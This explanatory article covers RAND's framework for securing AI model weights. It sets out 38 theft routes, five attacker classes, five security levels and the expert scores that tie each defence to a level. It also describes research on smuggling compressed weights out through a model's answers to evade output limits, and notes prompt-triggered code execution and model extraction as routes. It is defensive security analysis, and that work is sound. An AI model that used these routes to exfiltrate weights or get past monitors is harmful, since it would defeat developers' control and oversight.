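# Inventories of the ways AI model weights can be stolen, and how they set security requirements

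## Model weights, classes of attacker and security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's consent. Security researchers have therefore drawn up inventories of the ways a thief could reach the weights. Developers and policymakers can use these to decide how much protection a model needs. Such an inventory lists the routes to the weights, the attackers judged able to use each route, and defences to match. The main one is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND. It lists 38 routes and sorts both attackers and defences into five grades.

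### What a thief gains

A trained large language model turns text into more text through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are numbers used in that arithmetic. There is roughly one for each connection in the network, plus offsets called biases, which RAND counts among the weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly, using an enormous body of data, until the model's output is good. The result is, in practical terms, a large file. Jason Clinton, then the chief information security officer of the AI company Anthropic, told a reporter for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* (2023) that he spent, by his estimate, almost half of his working time protecting "that one file", which was about a terabyte.

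Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, or train it further for a new purpose, without doing any research of their own. Most other stolen data, such as a customer list or a set of engineering drawings, is useful only for the information it reveals, which the thief still has to act on.

Training a model also costs far more than running a stolen copy. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the computing cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word, and four of them make about three words). At that rate, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief without an efficient data centre would probably pay more per token, but the gap is large enough to cover the difference. In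 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, the report's lead author, added that the training figures leave out talent and infrastructure, so the true saving is larger.

Besides the weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its parts connect. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

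Theft also removes the developer's control over the model. A company that serves a model over the internet sees each request and can refuse it or close the account. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and nobody can recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, by early 2024 in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's first Llama model and a model from the French company Mistral.

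### Why weights and not the rest

RAND argues for protecting weights ahead of an AI company's other valuable secrets, partly because of their value and partly because a defender can realistically keep them secure. The weights are valuable because they combine the results of all the expensive inputs: computing power, data and improvements in training methods. Someone who steals only one of those inputs still has to find the others.

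Weights are more practical to protect than a model's architecture or training data. An architecture is small enough to send over a network in moments or for an engineer to memorize, and many employees need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the company never had exclusive control of it. Weights run to terabytes, and a single terabyte takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second, which gives a defender time to notice a theft, or a reason to cap the connection's speed. The company can also keep the weights on a few guarded machines, because most people who use a model need only its answers, which an interface can deliver without exposing the weights.

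Source code gets less attention in this argument, though much the same reasoning applies to it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on the theft of research know-how, describes AI researchers' code as sitting on developers' own hard drives and in documentation and collaboration tools, which lack the protection of a guarded server.

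The size argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, a measure that sharply divided the experts RAND interviewed. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use. Commercial models must also stay online to answer customers, so a company cannot keep their weights offline.

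These choices limit RAND's scope to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND leaves out tampering with a model, knocking it offline and misusing it through the developer's own service. It also leaves out models whose weights are already public, since guarding one copy of a published file does not stop people from getting another.

People still disagree about which models deserve protection, which is a separate question from how to secure them. When RAND's interim findings appeared in 2023, VentureBeat reported them alongside a Stanford policy brief that found the evidence that open models add risk "quite limited", and quoted a software executive who thought it was too late to worry about leaks. RAND takes no side in this dispute. Its framework describes roughly what it would take to secure a model's weights against a given attacker, if they are worth securing.

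### Vectors, exfiltration and zero-days

An attack vector is a distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to reaching, opening or copying the weights. It is usually only one step in a theft. Suppose an attacker tricks an employee into giving up a password, uses that account to gain wider permissions, and then finds a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. These are three vectors in RAND's list, each with its own defences. The attacker still has to move the file out of the victim's systems, a stage security specialists call exfiltration.

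Not all vectors involve computers. The list also covers bribery, extortion and armed break-ins.

Discussions of the more capable attackers often mention zero-days. A zero-day is a software flaw that its vendor does not yet know of or has not yet mitigated. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has had to deal with it. Defenders cannot fix a zero-day by updating their software, because no update for it exists, so they have to assume that some attackers will get past any single piece of software.

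### Five classes of attacking operation

How much an attack vector matters depends on who can use it. RAND therefore defines five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class sets rough limits on the attackers' people, time and money, and on what they have in place before they start.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
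| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for an insider, significant access to sensitive resources |
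| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades; the same state resources |

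The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. They mark points on a continuum, and their titles are only illustrative. If a title and its definition conflict, the definition applies.

The table ranks operations rather than attackers. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it targets many victims and may count as OC3 when it spends months on one. Similarly, according to RAND, the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only the handful they care about most count as OC5. Whether a country's intelligence service can steal the weights therefore depends partly on how much it wants them.

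The budget column counts only spending on the specific operation, and a state that already has a stock of zero-days and a network of tapped cables can reuse them at little cost. RAND therefore warns against judging a system's security by what it would cost to build an attack from scratch.

Unlike the other classes, OC3 combines two kinds of attacker. Organised criminals have skill and money but start without inside access, while insiders may have neither but already have access. RAND groups them because robust protection against either takes a comparable level of investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. The defences for OC3 therefore include the measures against both groups. Because insiders are placed in OC3, protection against OC2 assumes no hostile employees, even though RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that stage.

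At least one developer, Google DeepMind, seems to have set out to defend against RAND's third class of attacker (OC3) without adopting all the defences of RAND's third security level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for the weights of models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. According to the newsletter commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), the level for misuse risks is now "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Those additions are aimed at nearly all the attackers in OC3.

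### Five security levels

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number. Because this definition doesn't specify how to achieve that protection, RAND gives each level a benchmark, which is a list of measures it estimates to be the minimum needed to reach that level. Each level builds on the previous ones, and the examples below illustrate how steeply the requirements rise.

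| Level | Outcome | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwarts amateur attempts | Multifactor login, access controls, best-effort encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Likely thwarts most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely thwarts cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Interfaces that resist copying; an insider threat programme; two independent layers of security |
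| SL4 | Likely thwarts most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Limits on output speed built into hardware; four independent layers |
| SL5 | "Could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the top institutions | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

A system at SL1 to SL4 is described as one that will "likely thwart" its attackers, while at SL5 the wording weakens to a claim that someone could plausibly make. "Likely thwart" is a statement about probability, which a run of successful attacks could in principle refute. The SL5 wording is much closer to a statement about the quality of an argument.

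In 2024, RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible", that some of the necessary equipment had yet to be developed, and that companies would probably need help from the national security community. The experts it consulted disagreed widely about the upper levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

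Descriptions of SL5 tend to drop this caution. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the level as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, omitting "be claimed to" and "most" from RAND's definition. Elsewhere, RAND's 2024 report goes further and describes an SL5 system simply as protected from such operations. Readers who see "SL5" in a policy document should probably assume that the original qualifications still apply.

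### Where the scheme came from and who uses it

RAND published an interim version in 2023, a few months after the Llama leak. VentureBeat reported that it counted 40 "meaningfully distinct" vectors. At about the same time, a White House executive order, since revoked, required developers of the most powerful models to report who held their weights and how they protected them. RAND's final report followed in May 2024 and counted 38 vectors. Its summary says "approximately" 38, which seems right, since the total depends on how techniques are separated. A June 2024 revision corrected formatting and made one addition to the appendix that describes the vectors.

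RAND offered the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. Others have since relied on them more heavily than that. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), proposed a national effort to reach the top level (SL5). Thiergart and colleagues took the name SL5 and the billion-dollar attacker from RAND for their draft standard, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the five attacker classes unchanged in their inventory of 44 ways to steal research know-how.

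This uptake shows that the vocabulary is useful, but it is much weaker evidence that the underlying judgements are correct, because many of the same people are involved each time. Nevo is an author of the 2024 report, the 2025 proposal and the 2026 inventory. Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables, all current or former security chiefs at large AI or cloud companies, appear in the acknowledgements of both the RAND report and the SL5 standard.

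## The 38 routes to the weights and how they are grouped

RAND's 2024 inventory lists 38 attack vectors, from guessing a password to seizing a data centre with soldiers, and groups them into nine categories. The table below includes them all under RAND's titles, some shortened, and the last column describes each technique in plain words.

| Category | Vector | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
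| Running unauthorized code | Vulnerabilities with a patch | Attacks software that the victim has not updated |
| | Reported but not fully patched vulnerabilities | Uses a known flaw before a complete fix exists |
| | Individual zero-days | Finds or buys a flaw the vendor does not know about |
| | Zero-days at scale | Draws on a large, steady supply of such flaws |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering | Tricks staff into giving access, for example with a fake login page |
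| | Password brute-forcing and cracking | Guesses passwords by machine |
| | Exposed credentials | Uses passwords or keys that someone left in the open |
| | Expanding illegitimate access | Turns a small foothold into wider permissions |
| Undermining the access control system itself | Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | Breaks the scheme that scrambles data or checks identities |
| | Intentional backdoors | Uses a hidden weakness that someone built in on purpose |
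| | Code vulnerabilities | Exploits programming errors in the access control software |
| | Secret material that undermines a protocol | Steals a master key on which many systems rely |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | Incorrect configuration or policy implementation | Gets in through a wrong setting or a rule nobody applied |
| | Additional copies of sensitive data | Takes a backup or leftover copy with weaker protection |
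| | Alternative authentication or access schemes | Logs in by a neglected route, such as password recovery |
| AI-specific attack vectors | Existing vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack | Exploits flaws in the software and chips that train and run models |
| | Intentional machine-learning supply chain compromise | Sabotages those tools before the victim receives them |
| | Prompt-triggered code execution | Writes a prompt that makes an AI application run harmful code |
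| | Model extraction | Works out weights from the model's answers |
| | Model distillation | Trains a copycat model on the answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Digital access to air-gapped networks | Reaches a network with no outside connection, often by USB drive |
| | Side-channel attacks | Infers secrets from power use, sound, timing or radio emissions |
| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Listens to conversations or taps cables |
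| Unauthorized physical access to systems | Direct physical access | Reaches a sensitive machine, for example by posing as a cleaner |
| | Malicious placement of portable devices | Leaves a rigged USB drive or cable for staff to plug in |
| | Devices in other locations | Tampers with a laptop or phone at a home, hotel or airport |
| | Evasion of physical access control systems | Defeats digital locks, cameras or alarms |
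| | Penetration of physical hardware security | Drills, freezes or disrupts a tamper-resistant device |
| | Armed break-in | Sends trained agents who may use violence |
| | Military takeover | Seizes the site by force |
| Supply chain attacks | Services and equipment | Compromises products the company uses |
| | Code and infrastructure in the codebase | Corrupts outside code that the company builds into its own |
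| | Vendors with access to information | Breaks into a supplier that holds the company's data |
| Human intelligence (working through people) | Bribes and cooperation | Pays or persuades an insider to help |
| | Extortion | Threatens an insider, or the insider's family |
| | Candidate placement | Gets an agent hired |
| | Organizational leverage attacks | Uses an investment, partnership or legal hold to gain access |
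| | Organizationally approved access | Gets access with the consent of the company's leaders |

RAND acknowledges that most security specialists will recognise most of these routes, and it included the everyday ones for readers from outside the field. It also found that some senior specialists had never heard of certain tools or thought them infeasible, especially tools that only well-funded states possess.

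### What earns a place on the list

RAND collected candidate vectors from published sources and from the experts it interviewed. Because the inventory covers only theft, it leaves out poisoning a model's training data and manipulative prompts that don't lead to the running of code. For each candidate, the team then looked for evidence that someone had used the technique successfully in a real attack on a digital system. A vector went on the list if it met any one of three conditions:

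- RAND found evidence of successful use in the real world.
- A majority of the experts who commented on the vector judged it "nascent but likely". Several of the AI-specific vectors qualified this way.
- Several experts testified that real uses exist but that the evidence is not public. This covered a small number of advanced techniques used by some states.

According to RAND, attackers have used the vast majority of the 38 attack vectors in practice. RAND doesn't specify which condition for inclusion each vector met, so readers have to work that out from the examples in the report's appendix.

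Evidence of real use is the strongest of the three grounds, because it shows that the technique can work. But the victims were mostly banks, retailers, software companies and government agencies, and they lost passwords, money or personal records. These cases don't by themselves show that the same techniques could steal a file of several terabytes from a guarded server. The examples also vary in kind. For tamper-resistant hardware, RAND lists laboratory methods such as freezing memory chips, and names no victim. For access that a company's leaders approve, its one example is a wiretap tool that the FBI used with court authorisation.

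A route needs only one success to be included, so the list doesn't show how often each route is used. It gives phishing, which criminals carry out in enormous volume, the same standing as an armed raid. RAND deals with likelihood separately, through expert ratings. There are also fewer public cases involving the more capable attackers. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that defenders see tens of thousands of examples a year from the two weakest classes of attacker, but that "there is huge uncertainty" about the strongest.

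The second ground, a majority of experts, is a forecast. Its weight depends on how many experts commented and how closely they agreed, but RAND publishes neither figure. Few may have commented on each vector, since most experts in the related rating exercise gave feedback on only a minority of them. Their views on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible, and a majority vote would hide that disagreement. There is still a good case for including such vectors, because leaving them out until a theft became public would not help the first victim.

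Secret testimony is the hardest evidence to assess because no outsider can check it. Asking for several witnesses protects against one person's mistake, but less so if they all heard of the same operation or if their work inclines them to see the threat as large. Six of RAND's 32 interviewees were national security officials, so probably few interviewees could vouch for a state's hidden methods.

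Leaving this testimony out would have been worse, because many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. A list built only on published cases would therefore omit some techniques used by the attackers that the highest security levels are meant to stop. Accepting the testimony seems right for a checklist of things to consider, but the testimony would be a weak basis for any claim about how often these attacks happen.

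### Nine categories sorted in three ways

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who kept the same nine categories for their 2026 inventory, explain that each one groups its vectors by whichever feature is most useful in practice. "Undermining the access control system itself" groups them by the attacker's target, "Human intelligence" by method, and "Nontrivial access to data or networks" by the kind of access the attacker needs.

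Some of the remaining categories fit this scheme better than others. Supply chain attacks are grouped by their target, the company's suppliers, and running unauthorized code is a method. The AI-specific category is the least uniform because it combines attacks on machine-learning software with extraction and distillation, which need only the model's ordinary answers.

RAND says it divided the vectors into categories "primarily for readability" and acknowledges that the categories overlap. It describes sabotage of the machine-learning supply chain as a variation on supply chain attacks in general, which also overlap with deliberate backdoors. It says unauthorized physical access could count as a subcategory of nontrivial access, since someone who can touch a machine can usually get at the information on it. Hacking a digital lock is also much the same as running unauthorized code on any other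 device.

RAND has practical reasons for some of these double entries. Sabotaging machine-learning tools may take less skill at finding software flaws and more knowledge of machine learning, so different people could do it. Zero-days get two entries because the number an attacker has affects which defences work. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence may stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but an attacker with 50 can break the monitoring software as well.

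Because of the overlaps, the number of vectors in a category is not very informative. Physical access has seven vectors and supply chains have three, but one of those three, services and equipment, covers everything from graphics chips and office printers to the wiring in the walls. If a company announced that it had dealt with 35 of the 38 vectors, we would learn almost nothing about its security.

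The routes can also easily be divided differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 of their 44 vectors as inherited from the 2024 list, but only about 30 titles match. Eight of the older titles are missing, including password brute-forcing and model distillation, and the report includes eight other titles that are not in the 2024 list but are not flagged as new. Some of the missing eight are probably covered by broader entries.

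One cause may be that the 2024 test for inclusion did not state when two techniques count as separate. The 2026 test requires that a vector call for different defences from the others and that security professionals be able to tell it apart from them.

### Are the categories independent paths?

The grouping matters more for defence. RAND argues that attack vectors from separate categories "can often act as independent paths" to the weights. On this view, extra spending against unauthorized code does not make up for a gap in physical security or in the handling of insiders. Nevo similarly told 80,000 Hours that security is "roughly a weakest link kind of game".

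RAND's examples support the claim. If a forgotten copy of the weights sits on a poorly protected machine, a thief can ignore the well-protected one. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because an attacker can collect the model's answers as a customer. Nevo gives the example of a company where 50 employees can read the weights. If the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that at least one will is still almost two-thirds. With ten such employees, it would be about 18%.

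These examples are unusual because each describes a nearly complete theft, while most vectors are only steps towards one. A rigged USB cable gives an attacker control of one computer. Many experts think a side channel carries too little data to leak a full set of weights, so an attacker is more likely to use it to steal a key that unlocks the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a real campaign will typically combine several vectors from different categories. RAND's catalogue of cases, for example, lists the Stuxnet sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme under zero-days, direct physical access and vendors.

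When thefts take several steps, a defender can stop many of them at a step they share. This matters because closing a single route may reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose a thief has three independent ways of reaching the weights, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Closing one of them completely only lowers that to 75%, which illustrates RAND's point about gaps.

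If all three ways stay open but the thief must also get the file past an exit control that fails one time in five, the overall chance drops to 0.875 × 0.2, or 17.5%. But the chance rises to 57.5% if one of the three ways avoids the exit control, perhaps because that way ends with someone carrying off a backup drive.

RAND's advice relies more on attack routes sharing steps than its remark about independent paths suggests. The urgent priorities in the summary of RAND (2024) include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces through which people use the model. Each of these measures protects against several categories of attack. For example, giving fewer people access leaves fewer employees to bribe, fewer useful passwords to steal and fewer laptops worth tampering with. The experts agreed more about which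 measures belonged in the benchmarks than about which ones mattered most.

Another priority is defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that one can fail without disaster. If each layer fails one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, an attacker gets through two layers one time in 100 and through four layers one time in 10,000. In practice the failures may well be related, because a large stock of zero-days can defeat several layers together. RAND also heard that some staff, for example in legal or system administration roles, hold emergency access, including all the relevant encryption keys, that bypasses many of the defences.

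### The exit as a shared barrier

A limit on outgoing data is the clearest candidate for a barrier that many chains must cross. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, modelled a thief who has already taken over the server and smuggles the weights out inside the model's ordinary answers to accounts under the thief's control. The number of days needed is

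T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can hide stolen data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. How the thief got into the server appears nowhere in the formula. A zero-day, a stolen password and a bribed administrator all lead to the same wait.

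Compressing the weights can weaken this barrier. By the same formula, a thief who needs 100 days and faces a 1% chance of detection each day succeeds about 37% of the time. Brown and colleagues compressed a small open model sixteenfold, and after some retraining its accuracy on a standard knowledge test was only 1.6% lower. The same compression would cut the 100 days to about six and raise the thief's chance of success to 94%.

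Defenders can use compression too. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers briefly, then compressed the rewrites to roughly 3 or 4% of the original answers' size. The receiving end needs a smaller model to decode them. If legitimate answers take up less room, a developer can set a tighter limit on outgoing data without cutting off its customers.

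Some routes avoid an exit limit, and research on such limits has to exclude them. Brown and colleagues exclude a physical insider who could copy the weights to a USB drive. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) treats the theft as a contest between a hijacked server and a defender, and excludes side channels, uploads through a developer's laptop and theft of the device that holds the model. As RAND argues, a company still needs separate measures against those routes. It also needs them against distillation, because the thief collects the model's answers, which the limit has to let through.

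## Expert ratings of who can use which route

Many of the 38 routes need skills or resources that most thieves lack, so a company only has to close the ones its likely attackers could use. RAND relied on a panel of experts to identify those routes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) combines the panel's opinions into 190 scores, one for each pairing of a route with a class of attacker. These scores help determine which defences each security level requires.

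### How the team collected the ratings

RAND lists 32 interviewees, although its conclusion mentions 31:

- eight senior information security staff at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models
- six other senior staff at those companies
- six national security officials who specialise in information security
- six prominent experts from the information security industry
- four independent AI experts who had previously worked at frontier AI organisations
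- two experts on insider threats

More than half of the panel (18 of 32) worked, or had worked, at the kind of company the report is meant to protect. These people know the systems best, but their employers would have to pay for whatever the report recommended. Only two people specialised in insider threats, and the list includes no group of experts in physical break-ins, though some of the officials may have had that experience.

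The first interviews were open-ended. In the protocol Nevo and colleagues published, interviewers asked which routes developers overlook, which attacks have public examples and which defences should come first. They varied the wording and skipped questions outside a person's expertise. They also asked whom else to interview. Such referrals are a sensible way to find specialists, but they can keep a panel within one professional network.

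Experts first used a common scoring system to estimate how feasible the attack vectors were. The team then showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections. Finally, it held workshops where the experts could debate in person and comment again. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong.

Each published score is a rough, rounded average, not a calculated mean. Some experts gave ranges or verbal comments instead of numbers, so the team looked for what RAND calls a "center of mass" of opinion. Another team might have drawn slightly different scores from the same comments.

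This procedure makes silence hard to interpret, because an expert who didn't comment on a tentative score may have agreed with it or may have known nothing about the subject. Agreement is more likely for a common technique such as phishing, but ignorance may well explain silence about an obscure one such as reading a chip's radio emissions. Seeing the tentative score first may also have biased some experts towards it.

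A score could be based on quite a small number of opinions. If each of the 32 experts had commented on a quarter of the vectors, for example, each vector would have had eight raters on average, including only one or two national security officials. RAND doesn't publish the actual figures.

The team also disregarded any opinion that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attackers who had already carried it out several times. This is reasonable, but it probably pushes scores up, because known attacks can show that a score is too low but not that it is too high.

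### What a score measures

Scores run from 1 to 5, and each one stands for a band of probability:

| Score | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% |
| 2 | 20–40% |
| 3 | 40–60% |
| 4 | 60–80% |
| 5 | More than 80% |

The attack is a single operation by one attacker against one victim. RAND asked the experts to picture the victim as an average technology company at SL1, with only the security that is available everywhere. Such a company has multifactor login, a firewall and antivirus software, and it usually installs updates within two weeks. But if a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as a tamper-resistant device, the experts were to assume that the victim had that defence.

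An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even when further steps remain. For example, getting code to run counts only if it runs somewhere that brings the attacker closer to the weights, which excludes a random company device with no useful permissions.

The probability also accounts for whether the victim has the weakness, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would choose to, given the costs and risks. Military takeover probably scores only 2, even for OC5, because attackers would be reluctant to attempt it. RAND describes seizing a facility as "not too difficult" for a state, but expects enormous costs and significant retaliation.

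RAND gives two conflicting descriptions of the attacker being scored. In a note to the score table, Nevo and colleagues describe an arbitrary member of the class, but in their longer explanation they describe whichever member is best at that attack. The experts probably used the longer version, since they were given it.

The difference matters most for OC3, which includes criminal gangs, terrorists and disgruntled employees. If each score is for the OC3 attacker best able to use that vector, the column as a whole describes an attacker who may not exist, with a gang's hacking skills and a senior researcher's access. Some of the scores would then be too high for a company that worries only about gangs, or only about its own staff.

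The scores rate individual routes, not the probability of a theft. Social engineering scores 3 for amateurs, which means someone with $1,000 and a few days has roughly an even chance of tricking staff at an SL1 company in a way that helps them steal the weights. The amateur would still have to find the weights, get read access to them and move a very large file out of the building or over the network.

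Multiplying the scores for several steps doesn't give the probability of a theft either. Each score already takes into account the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks the step depends on, so multiplying would count some difficulties twice.

### The scores

The table below gives the scores for all 38 vectors. An asterisk marks those that Nevo and colleagues thought could change very rapidly. The last column gives the weakest class that scores above 1, RAND's threshold for calling a vector feasible.

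| Category | Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Vulnerabilities with a patch | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | OC1 |
| | Reported but not fully patched vulnerabilities | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | OC1 |
| | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | OC2 |
| | Zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | OC3 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering* | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | OC1 |
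| | Password brute-forcing and cracking* | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | OC1 |
| | Exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | OC1 |
| | Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | OC1 |
| Undermining the access control system itself | Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | OC3 |
| | Intentional backdoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | OC4 |
| | Code vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | OC3 |
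| | Secret material that undermines a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | OC3 |
| Bypassing the primary security system altogether | Incorrect configuration or policy implementation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | OC1 |
| | Additional copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | OC1 |
| | Alternative authentication or access schemes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | OC3 |
| AI-specific attack vectors | Existing vulnerabilities in the machine-learning stack* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | OC2 |
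| | Intentional machine-learning supply chain compromise* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | OC2 |
| | Prompt-triggered code execution* | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | OC1 |
| | Model extraction* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | OC4 |
| | Model distillation* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | OC3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | OC3 |
| | Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | OC4 |
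| | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | OC3 |
| Unauthorized physical access to systems | Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | OC3 |
| | Malicious placement of portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | OC1 |
| | Devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | OC3 |
| | Evasion of physical access control systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | OC4 |
| | Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | OC4 |
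| | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | OC4 |
| | Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | OC5 |
| Supply chain attacks | Services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | OC2 |
| | Code and infrastructure in the codebase | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | OC2 |
| | Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | OC3 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | OC3 |
| | Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | OC3 |
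| | Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | OC4 |
| | Organizational leverage attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | OC4 |
| | Organizationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | OC3 |

Amateurs score above 1 on ten vectors but reach 3 on only three: unpatched software, social engineering and exposed credentials. All three depend heavily on someone at the company being careless.

The average score rises most between OC2 and OC3, from about 1.6 to 2.7. Bribery and extortion each rise from 1 to 4. Part of this rise may come from the mix of insiders and gangs in OC3.

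For OC5, the strongest attackers, 20 of the 38 vectors score 5, including all five human intelligence vectors. Attacks on the access control system are harder. None of them scores 5, and intentional backdoors score only 2.

A larger budget raises an attacker's ratings more for some routes than for others. The rating for exploiting incorrect configuration stays at 3 from OC3 to OC5, probably because even a very rich attacker can't use a mistake the victim hasn't made. The rating for finding stray copies of the weights reaches 5 at OC4, so the experts seem to have thought that a determined state operation would usually find one.

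Nine vectors score 1 for every class up to OC3 and more than 1 for a stronger class. Eight of them become feasible at OC4:

- intentional backdoors
- model extraction
- side-channel attacks
- evasion of physical access controls
- penetration of hardware security
- armed break-ins
- candidate placement
- organizational leverage

The ninth is military takeover, which becomes feasible only at OC5. In its text, RAND puts the number of vectors feasible only for OC4 or OC5 at eight, perhaps because it overlooked military takeover. Its summary gives a third figure, "about a dozen" vectors that are likely infeasible for non-state attackers.

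RAND calls vectors with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", which is generous because the score covers chances of success of up to one in five.

### How scores become requirements

RAND first requires a defence against a vector at the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that vector. A score above 1 corresponds to more than about a 20% chance that a single operation by that class succeeds.

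Amateurs score 3 on attacks against software that the victim hasn't updated, so the defence against them belongs in SL1. Under the SL1 benchmark, companies must update their devices within two weeks of a release, or within a month in difficult cases. At SL2, staff devices get security updates within seven days and production systems within 21. At SL3, Nevo and colleagues shorten these deadlines to two and seven days for critical updates. The rule determines only the level at which the defence starts, and the deadlines at higher levels are a matter of judgement.

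Side-channel attacks score 1 for the first three classes and 2 for OC4, so defences against them start only at SL4. At that level, machines that hold the weights can't share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. At SL5, the company also adds noise and time delays to its external connections so that an eavesdropper learns less from them.

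Applying the rule to the whole table gives the following distribution:

| Level at which the defence enters | Number of vectors |
|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 |
| SL2 | 5 |
| SL3 | 14 |
| SL4 | 8 |
| SL5 | 1 |

SL3 adds by far the most new vectors. Moving from SL2 to SL3 therefore requires protection against insiders, and also against large stocks of zero-days, attacks on air-gapped networks, wiretaps and tampering with laptops away from the office.

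These placements are sensitive to small changes in the scores. For 28 of the 38 vectors, the score that triggers the defence is exactly 2, so lowering it by one point would delay the defence by a level or, for military takeover, remove it from the scheme. One point is a small difference because the scores are rounded summaries of opinions that sometimes differed widely.

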